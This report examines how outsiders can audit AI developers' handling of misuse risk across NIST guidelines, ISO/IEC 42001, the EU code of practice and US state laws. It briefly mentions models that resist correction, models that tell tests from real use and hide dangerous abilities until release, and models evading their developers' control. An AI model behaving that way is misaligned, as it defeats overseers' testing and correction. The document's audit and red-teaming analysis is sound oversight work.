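# Risk-management standards for generative AI: can anyone check how developers manage misuse?

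## What misuse risk is and what makes a framework auditable

Misuse risk is the chance that people will deliberately use an artificial intelligence model to do harm, combined with how severe the harm would be. Generative models produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The same abilities that help someone draft a polite letter or find flaws in their own software can help others write fraudulent letters or break into systems. Developers, the companies that train these models, therefore publish policies on what users may do and on how the company limits the most serious dangers. Standards bodies have added guidelines, and governments have added pledges and laws. Whether anyone outside the company can check that a developer keeps its commitments depends a good deal on how precisely they are worded.

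### Misuse, accidents and misaligned models

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its magnitude, and misuse risk as the part that comes from deliberate acts. It limits its advice to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to the dangers that already exist without it. It describes specific risks using a four-part threat profile: the attacker, the attacker's task, the way the model would help, and the route by which damage follows. For example, a fraudster might want to phone someone while posing as their grandchild in trouble. The model imitates the grandchild's voice, and the grandparent transfers the money.

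Much of such a profile depends on factors outside the model. Somebody who wants to spread a disease still needs materials, equipment and a means of distribution, and existing controls on those may affect the risk more than anything a chatbot can explain. Tests of the model alone therefore measure only part of the risk.

Misuse is intentional, unlike the other ways AI does harm. If a coding assistant deletes its user's files by mistake, that is an accident. If a model pursues goals that its developer never intended, or resists correction, specialists call it misaligned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) groups accidents and misalignment under "unintended system behavior" and keeps intentional misuse separate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, draws a similar line between malicious use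 and malfunctions. The US AI Safety Institute left accidental harm out of its guideline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, accepted the focus on malicious actors in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but saw a need for further guidance on accidents and misalignment.

The categories overlap. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, is a failure of information security, but the thief can then remove the safeguards and misuse the model. Misalignment can also make a check on misuse less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, in which case a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

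### Catastrophic and everyday misuse

Catastrophic misuse means help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks on a very large scale. Everyday misuse covers fraud, blackmail, influence campaigns and fake intimate images of real people. It is called everyday because it happens often, though it can wreck a victim's life.

The evidence differs between these kinds of misuse. Fraud and fake images leave victims and case files. Bengio and colleagues call the harm well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. The risk from biological weapons has to be judged before there are cases. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. These judgements rest on experiments and forecasts, which are harder for an outsider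 to challenge than a count of complaints. For cyber misuse, there is evidence of both kinds. Criminals already use AI in routine attacks, and by November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) could cite models that had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

Developers mostly handle the two in different documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them and found that they tend to cover only predefined categories, such as weapons and offensive cyber operations. Rules on scams, deceptive campaigns and sexual images are mainly in the usage policy, which lists what users may not do. Someone who reads only the safety framework will therefore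 miss most of the misuse that people report. Brundage and colleagues rated the coverage of intentional misuse as partial, both in leading companies' policies and in the California and New York laws. Companies and legislators habitually make this division, but the Institute's guideline covers weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images together.

### Guidelines, standards, policies, pledges and laws

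NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that opened the Institute's second draft to comment until 15 March 2025, calls the draft's practices voluntary. The draft lets organisations meet its objectives in a manner they "deem appropriate and proportionate", and a developer that ignores it breaks no rule.

Committees agree on the text of an international standard by consensus, and a recognised body approves it and then reviews it every few years (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*). Some standards are certifiable, meaning they are written as requirements against which an outside firm can check an organisation and issue a certificate. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a customer can refuse to buy from a company that has no certificate.

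A company policy binds the company only as far as it chooses, because it can rewrite the policy. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. A pledge is a promise a company makes in public, usually to a government and alongside its competitors. A company would find it awkward to withdraw quietly from a public promise, but no court will enforce it. When AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

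A law is backed by an authority that can punish violations. A law can also make a weaker document enforceable. For example, California can fine a large developer for violating the safety framework that the developer itself wrote. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague frameworks will not clarify this.

### The parts of an audit

Auditing has an established vocabulary, and most of it applies to AI. The IAASB, the international board that sets auditing standards, treats audits as one kind of assurance engagement. In such an engagement, a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that gives other people more confidence about how well something meets a set of criteria.

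Suppose a developer states that it followed its safety framework when it released a model. The developer is the responsible party, and its conduct before the release is the subject matter. The framework supplies the criteria, the requirements the auditor checks that conduct against. The evidence might be test logs, meeting minutes, staff interviews and access to the model. The opinion is the auditor's written conclusion on whether the statement is true.

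Somebody also has to rely on the opinion, perhaps a regulator, a customer or an insurer. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires at least one intended user to be someone other than the party responsible for the information. A company's board can be that user when its managers are being scrutinised.

Criteria cause the most trouble in practice. ICAEW wants them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The IAASB framework also requires that the intended users have access to the criteria, and says an auditor should not accept the work without expecting to obtain the evidence needed. If the criteria are unsuitable, the auditor can narrow the work to an aspect they do suit, but may then have to warn readers that the opinion covers only that aspect. This could easily happen with AI. An auditor might confirm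 that a developer ran every test it had listed, on the dates it gave, and still have no basis for an opinion on whether the remaining risk was "acceptable".

Brundage and colleagues adapt the idea to developers of the most capable models. They define an audit as a rigorous third-party check that verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The confidence an auditor's opinion deserves depends on the access and effort behind it. At the end of 2025, they judged that no such audits yet existed, although some outside assessments came close.

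People use "audit" loosely for several related activities, including evaluation. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance by scoring its answers to a set of virology questions. The score alone does not show whether the company should have released the model, or whether anyone at the company acted on the result.

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find its flaws, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves much less, because real attackers may have more time, more skill or better luck. Evaluations and red-team exercises can both give an auditor evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing at the core of any audit of misuse. They draw on the experience of penetration testers, hackers whom companies hire to break into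 their own systems. These testers find weaknesses that a checklist of documented requirements would miss.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, system or person fulfils specified requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a note from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security as examples. Under the official vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate also covers only the requirements within its scope. A developer with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has satisfied a certifier about how it manages information security, but a buyer can't learn from the certificate whether the model will help write ransomware.

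The IAASB says practitioners should not call a report an "audit", a "review" or "assurance" if it does not meet the conditions for assurance, because this could confuse readers. Writers on AI have used all three words much more loosely.

### Four tests of auditability

A framework is auditable to the extent that an outsider can establish whether the developer kept to it. Each clause has to meet four tests:

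- The requirement is specific, so that two competent people with the same facts would agree on whether the developer met it.
- Someone outside the company can obtain the evidence.
- A named party decides, and so can answer for the decision.
- Failure has a consequence.

An accountant would recognise specific criteria and obtainable evidence as conditions for accepting an audit. The audit can go ahead without a named decision-maker or a set consequence, but if it finds that the developer broke its rule, nobody may be held responsible and the breach may have no consequence.

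Two invented clauses show the difference. Here is one in the style of many corporate policies:

> The company will apply safeguards as appropriate to models that present an elevated risk of misuse.

The clause fails every test. A developer complies if it installs a dozen filters, but also if it installs none after concluding that none were appropriate. No evidence could show a breach, because the clause specifies nothing that an auditor could check. It also assigns no one to decide what is appropriate or when a risk counts as elevated, and there would be no identifiable violation to penalize.

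The other clause reads:

> By 1 March 2027 the company will put 1,000 harmful biology requests to the model with its safeguards switched on. The model may give usable answers to no more than 10 of them. The chief risk officer judges the result and signs the record.

This clause is specific, although the meaning of a "usable" answer could be disputed, and it names the person who decides. The evidence consists of the requests, the answers and the signed record, but an outsider can obtain it only if the company agrees to share it or a contract or law requires access. The clause also sets no consequence if 11 requests succeed. Unless the company adds that it will then hold back the release, the consequence has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator that treats exceeding the limit as a breach.

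A clause can pass all four tests and still be a bad one. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one usable answer. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had met its limit even though the limit was far too high.

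Real frameworks often use vague wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They grant that this discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. That argument has some merit, because a numerical limit can become outdated within months as attackers learn new tricks, and a company that trains its model against a known list of requests can pass the test without making the model much safer. But these are reasons to revise precise clauses often and in public, since an outsider would still struggle to check a vague one.

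### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The material for such checks has built up quickly. In 2023 leading developers gave the White House voluntary commitments, and in November governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which recognised safety frameworks as a risk-management tool, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring similar regimes in New York and Illinois. In the European Union, developers can now show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. Even so, Bengio and colleagues described most risk management as voluntary in February 2026. The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities,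 followed on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories.

Someone checking whether a developer manages misuse as it claims can start with the rules that apply to that developer, including voluntary ones, because they supply the criteria. They can then read the developer's own framework clause by clause and examine the tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards on which it relies. Next, they can compare the published policy with what the company and its models do, and check the transparency and incident reports against both. Most of this needs only public material. An audit examines evidence that isn't public, and is worth commissioning once the checker knows which questions the public evidence leaves open. If the auditor finds a breach, someone needs the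 power and the will to act on it.

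## Voluntary standards an auditor can use

An auditor looking for ready-made criteria on misuse has one US guideline written for the purpose, NIST AI 800-1, which is still a draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released its second version in January 2025. It covers foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. The other voluntary standards address how an organisation manages AI in general, and cover misuse briefly or not at all.

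### The seven objectives of NIST AI 800-1

The draft has four layers. Each objective is an outcome, such as measuring misuse risk before release, and comes with practices. Each practice comes with recommendations on doing it well and a list of documentation that could show whether the developer did it. These lists are the most useful layer for an auditor, who can request the documents on them. If a developer chooses a different practice, the Institute suggests similar documentation and an explanation of why the alternative works at least as well.

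Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse before building the model. The developer forecasts what the new model will be able to do by looking at "proxy models", which are released models of similar ability. It then writes threat profiles and estimates the likelihood and impact of each. The suggested records include the list of profiles, the reasons for thinking the list is complete enough, and a comparison of earlier predictions with what happened once the proxy models were in use. An auditor should ask for that comparison early, because it shows how accurate the developer's forecasts have been.

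Under Objective 2, the developer plans which safeguards to use for each expected capability. It should also write down concrete steps to take if later measurements show the safeguards are inadequate. An auditor can check that the plan predates the test results, which makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that a bad result was tolerable.

Objective 3, protecting the model from theft, applies only "if necessary". The recommendations include penetration tests and controls that require two people to act together to access the weights. An unusually firm recommendation is that a developer that relies on keeping a model confidential should build it only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. The Institute doesn't define "sufficiently", but it points to established cybersecurity standards, where an auditor can find more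 exact requirements.

Objective 4 is to measure the risk, and the records it calls for come closest to audit evidence. For tests of capability, the Institute suggests keeping the tasks, the results, a representative part of the data and a description of the method detailed enough for others to repeat it. For red-team exercises, it wants a record of the team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, which lets a reader compare the team with a plausible attacker. If the team had two days and the attacker would have six months, the developer should allow for the difference.

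Objective 5 covers the release decision. The developer gathers evidence that its safeguards work before relying on them, estimates the remaining risk and considers leaving a safety margin for techniques that attackers will learn later. If it cannot manage the risk adequately, it decides whether to delay or change the release. It should record why it concluded that the risk was within its own tolerance. The guideline gives an auditor no way to judge that tolerance.

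After release, Objective 6 calls for monitoring, a process for responding to incidents, channels for reporting misuse and rewards for people who find flaws. It also calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a promise. Objective 7 calls for disclosure through regular transparency reports, sharing information with other companies and reporting misuse incidents. The developer keeps a good deal of control here too, because the Institute recommends that it define which events to report.

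The guideline is quite a good list of evidence but works poorly as a set of requirements, because no objective has a pass mark and many recommendations begin with "consider". A developer could consider a step, reject it and still be following the guideline.

### Marginal risk, open models and the appendix on evaluations

The Institute's baseline for marginal risk is the tools that attackers already have, including existing models. This is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over several. Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a difficult laboratory step with a search engine and 14 per cent can with a new model, an increase of 4 percentage points. A rival then releases a model that raises the rate to 18 per cent, measures it against the first model and also reports 4 points. After a third such release the rate is 22 per cent, more than double the original 10 per cent, yet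 no developer has reported an increase of more than 4 points. An auditor therefore has to know what baseline the developer used and from what date, because the Institute doesn't fix one.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, need different treatment, with some safeguards applied earlier, because the developer cannot take the weights back. NIST said it revised the second draft so that open developers could apply it in proportion. The Institute suggests offering a model through the company's own servers to learn how people use it before releasing the weights, using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and arranging with the platforms that host models to deal with versions altered for misuse. The important recommendation for an auditor is to red-team at every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the code and weights, because a test of the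 chatbot on the company's website is poor evidence about a model that people can download and retrain.

The second draft also added an appendix that sorts evaluations by the setting of the test, how it is graded, the role of humans, and how close the task comes to real misuse. How close the task comes determines what an auditor may conclude. If a model fails a task that experts think is much easier than the misuse, it probably cannot do what the misuse requires either. If it passes, that remains unknown, and the developer should move on to more expensive tests. A claim of safety based on an easy test therefore depends on why the experts thought the task easier and how hard the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, and an auditor can ask about both.

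### What commenters objected to

More than 70 experts commented on the July 2024 first draft. For an auditor, their most damaging objection concerned risk tolerance. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, wanted clearer guidance on how developers should determine a reasonable tolerance, and more openness about how they do it. The second draft still lets each organisation set its own tolerance. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among five requested changes.

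SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, had the opposite worry. It argued that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well enough to follow some of the practices, and proposed labelling those "aspirational". The Institute didn't adopt the label, but in a footnote it accepts that some objectives may be out of reach for now and that the practices may then only help a developer move towards them. The Institute is being honest about the science, but developers can use the footnote to excuse almost any shortfall unless someone has agreed beforehand which practices are feasible.

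SIIA (2024) also wanted guidance for the whole chain of companies that handle a model, and the second draft has a section for eight groups, from cloud providers to users. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a mechanism to report incidents after release. The second draft includes incident reporting, but as a practice for each developer to arrange. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, responded to the first draft by proposing to reorder the objectives to follow a model's life from pre-training to the aftermath of an incident. The Institute kept its seven objectives and shows in a diagram where each falls in that life. Supporters of open models seem to have had more success, since the AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

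On biology, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) wanted the guideline to cover specialised biological models explicitly and to say whether accidents were in scope. The Institute added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse but left out smaller, specialised models. It also left accidents out of the main guideline, though the appendix suggests that organisations may want to assess unintentional harm by researchers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) praised the appendix but pressed for more emphasis on accidents and for studies of whether safeguards reduce the risk. Without such studies, an auditor can confirm that a filter is running but can't tell how much it reduces the risk.

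### An unfinished guideline

NIST appears never to have completed AI 800-1. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists "processing consultation" as the latest step. The draft took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. In June 2025, as NIST records, the Commerce Secretary re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

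As of early December 2026, the centre's news list had no announcement of a final version of the draft. It did include two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 on the statistics of evaluations and AI 800-4 on monitoring models after release. ExecutiveGov reported, though, that NIST planned to draw on the draft for a set of security controls for AI systems.

Part of the subject has moved to a new document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which the centre opened to comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the heading under which NIST now files its AI work, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Better uplift studies would help measure marginal risk, which is the weakest part of AI 800-1, but they would not replace its objectives on planning, security or disclosure. An auditor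 can still use the 2025 draft if the engagement letter names the version and the developer agrees to it, but no one should describe a developer as compliant with a NIST standard on misuse.

### NIST's general framework and its generative AI profile

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are to set up responsibilities and policies ("Govern"), identify the context and the risks ("Map"), assess those risks ("Measure"), and prioritise and respond to them ("Manage"). Each function is divided into outcomes. Under Measure 2.7, for instance, the organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the result. An auditor can check whether the document exists, but a company whose system did badly in the evaluation could still produce it.

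The Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, adapts this framework to generative models. NIST issued the final version in July 2024, alongside the first draft of AI 800-1. The Profile lists twelve risks and a little over 200 suggested actions. Several of the risks are forms of misuse, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images. Others, such as false statements by the model or damage to the environment, have little to do with misuse. An auditor would have to pick out the actions relevant to misuse and agree on them with the developer. One advantage of the Profile's wider coverage is that it includes everyday harms that companies' safety frameworks tend to omit.

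Both documents remain in use. The White House called for changes to the framework in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, but NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed in September 2026, still lists it under its old name. NIST has also proposed a profile for critical infrastructure.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is the only one in this group that leads to a certificate. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The company must define what the system covers, assess and treat its risks, and consider how its AI affects people and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company explains in a "statement of applicability" which it uses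 and why it leaves out the rest.

To get the certificate, a company runs the system long enough to build up records and then hires a certification body. Its auditors first review the documents to judge whether the company is ready. In a second stage, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the written procedures. The company has to deal with any failures they find. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full reassessment at the end.

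A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), gives guidance on managing AI risk, but organizations can't be certified against it. Another, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), tells certification bodies what their auditors must know and how they should conduct these audits.

None of this tests a model's resistance to misuse. A company might find that its chatbot answers one in twenty requests for a working phishing kit. It records the finding, decides that the risk is acceptable under its own criteria, gets a senior manager's signature and reviews the decision a year later. A certifier might question the judgement, but the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, and the company could well keep its certificate. The certificate does mean that an outsider examines the company's internal records every year, a check that a developer has not undergone if it has only announced its support for the NIST framework.

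Several large developers hold certificates. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 that covers Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several companies. Anthropic followed in January 2025 with a certificate from the firm Schellman for its AI management system. Google and Microsoft have certificates for cloud and office products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot has relied heavily on models that OpenAI trained, and those training decisions are outside the scope of Microsoft's certificate, which covers only how Microsoft manages the product. Scopes also change as companies add products. A checker should ask for the current certificate and the statement of applicability, and see whether they cover the model in question and the teams that test it for misuse.

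### European harmonised standards

In the European Union, a voluntary standard can gain legal effect. If the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the AI Act, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. By the end of 2025 it had cited no harmonised standards under the Act.

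Even when complete, these standards will be of limited use for checking how developers manage misuse, because the Commission requested them for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. For now, the EU relies on its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Turning a practice into an audit criterion

None of these documents sets a pass mark for misuse, so an auditor has to write one and get the developer to agree to it. For example, in Practice 6.1 of AI 800-1, which covers monitoring, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers "periodically assess the effectiveness of misuse detection systems, including through red-teaming". For documentation, it suggests a summary of the monitoring mechanisms and of the methods for determining whether they work. A developer could supply all of that without revealing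 how much misuse it catches.

The missing measurement is a detection rate. Testers could stage misuse attempts from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the monitors flag within a day. The number of attempts needed depends on the detection rate they want to demonstrate. If a system caught only 95 per cent of such attempts, its chance of catching 59 out of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5 per cent. A perfect score on 59 attempts is therefore fairly strong evidence of a detection rate above 95 per cent. The test also needs harmless conversations and a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every conversation would get a perfect score on the misuse attempts.

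The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the monitoring team's own summary. The auditor would want the list of staged attempts, sealed before the test, and the system's original logs with their times. With invented but plausible figures, the finished criterion might read:

> Each quarter, testers independent of the monitoring team run 1,000 harmless conversations and 59 staged misuse attempts drawn at random from a sealed list that covers every current threat profile. The developer passes if its monitors flag all 59 attempts within 24 hours and no more than 10 of the harmless conversations. The auditor receives the sealed list and the original logs. The head of safety signs the result. If the developer fails, it repairs the system and repeats the test within 30 days.

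The criterion is now specific but strict. A system that catches 99 per cent of attempts would fail about 45 per cent of the time, because it would miss at least one of the 59. A larger sample that tolerates a few misses would treat good systems more fairly, but it would cost more. The result also holds only for attempts like those on the list. A developer can pass every quarter and still miss a new criminal method that isn't on the list, so the list should change with the threat profiles.

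The table compares the standards as sources of criteria for an audit of misuse.

| Standard | Subject | Specificity on misuse | Certifiable? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | Misuse of foundation models | Detailed practices and records, no pass marks | No | Voluntary; apparently never completed |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | AI risk in any organisation | Low; general outcomes | No | Voluntary |
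| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Twelve risks of generative AI, some of them misuse | Moderate; suggested actions, no pass marks | No | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management system for AI | Low; exact about process, but the company sets its own risk criteria | Yes | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on AI risk management | Low | No | Voluntary |
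| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify AI management systems | None; concerns the certifiers | No; accreditors use it to assess certifiers | Applies to certifiers through accreditation |
| European harmonised standards (in preparation) | Mainly high-risk AI systems under the AI Act | Low for general-purpose models | Depends on the standard | Voluntary; presumption of legal conformity once the Commission cites them |

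## What laws and government pledges require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union does much the same through a code of practice under its AI Act. In every case the developer writes the framework itself, so these rules specify which documents must exist and which authority receives them, but seldom how safe a model has to be. Six companies have also promised the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, though no law backs the promise.

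### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, and the European Commission can designate others. A company's revenue makes no difference. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 describes them only briefly, and on its own it would give an auditor less to work with than the NIST draft does.

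The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. A developer that signs it agrees to write a framework, define risk tiers by what a model can do, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each new model, it sends the EU's AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

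The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators don't have to establish whether the developer kept to its framework, so their work is not an audit. A checker should ask whether the developer relied on an exception, and for which risks.

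Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, but the company has to satisfy the Commission by other means, and outsiders can't hold it to the Code's more detailed wording.

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Later amendments to the Act mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems; they leave Article 55 and the Code in place. So the AI Office can now check a developer's report independently, but it is not required to do so for any particular model.

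### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two state laws follow it closely. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of third parties. The developer must publish the framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A company could set its biological threshold at a model that helps a novice grow a virus,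 or at one that helps a trained virologist, and either choice would cover the topic of thresholds.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, if at all. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

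The ban on false statements may be the most useful clause for anyone checking a developer's claims. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A misleading sentence in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards, can therefore have legal consequences.

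Nearly all of these duties depend on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
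- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The condition on human oversight seems to exclude some serious misuse. The Act covers the risk that an AI agent attacks a power grid on its own, but if a criminal gang directs the agent at every step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it harms, because humans were supervising. A developer that took the definition literally could leave much of the most serious cyber misuse out of its framework without breaking the law.

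An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required outside audits, but that requirement was removed. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which analyses the bill after the Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025, lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections among the bill's contents, but no audits. Developers must still describe any use of third parties. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

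### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes adopt most of California's approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. That probably makes compliance easier for companies, but California's text isn't very specific either.

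New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it was enacted. An early amendment removed the original bill's requirement for third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act has no such prohibition, and neither do the laws of California and Illinois.

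New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules. If its powers are broad enough, it could specify how precise a threshold has to be or what a risk summary must contain, which would improve auditability more than any duty already in the Act.

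### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act revived the duty that the other two states had dropped. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start to register. The duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

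Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read these on company premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

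The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the staff who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain what information they reviewed, so readers can judge how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Act doesn't guarantee even these authorities an unredacted version.

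The audit covers compliance with only one section of the Act, the one on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so an auditor could confirm substantial compliance without checking whether the company had reported every incident. But the audited section also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to examine what people at the company did, not only whether a document is on the website.

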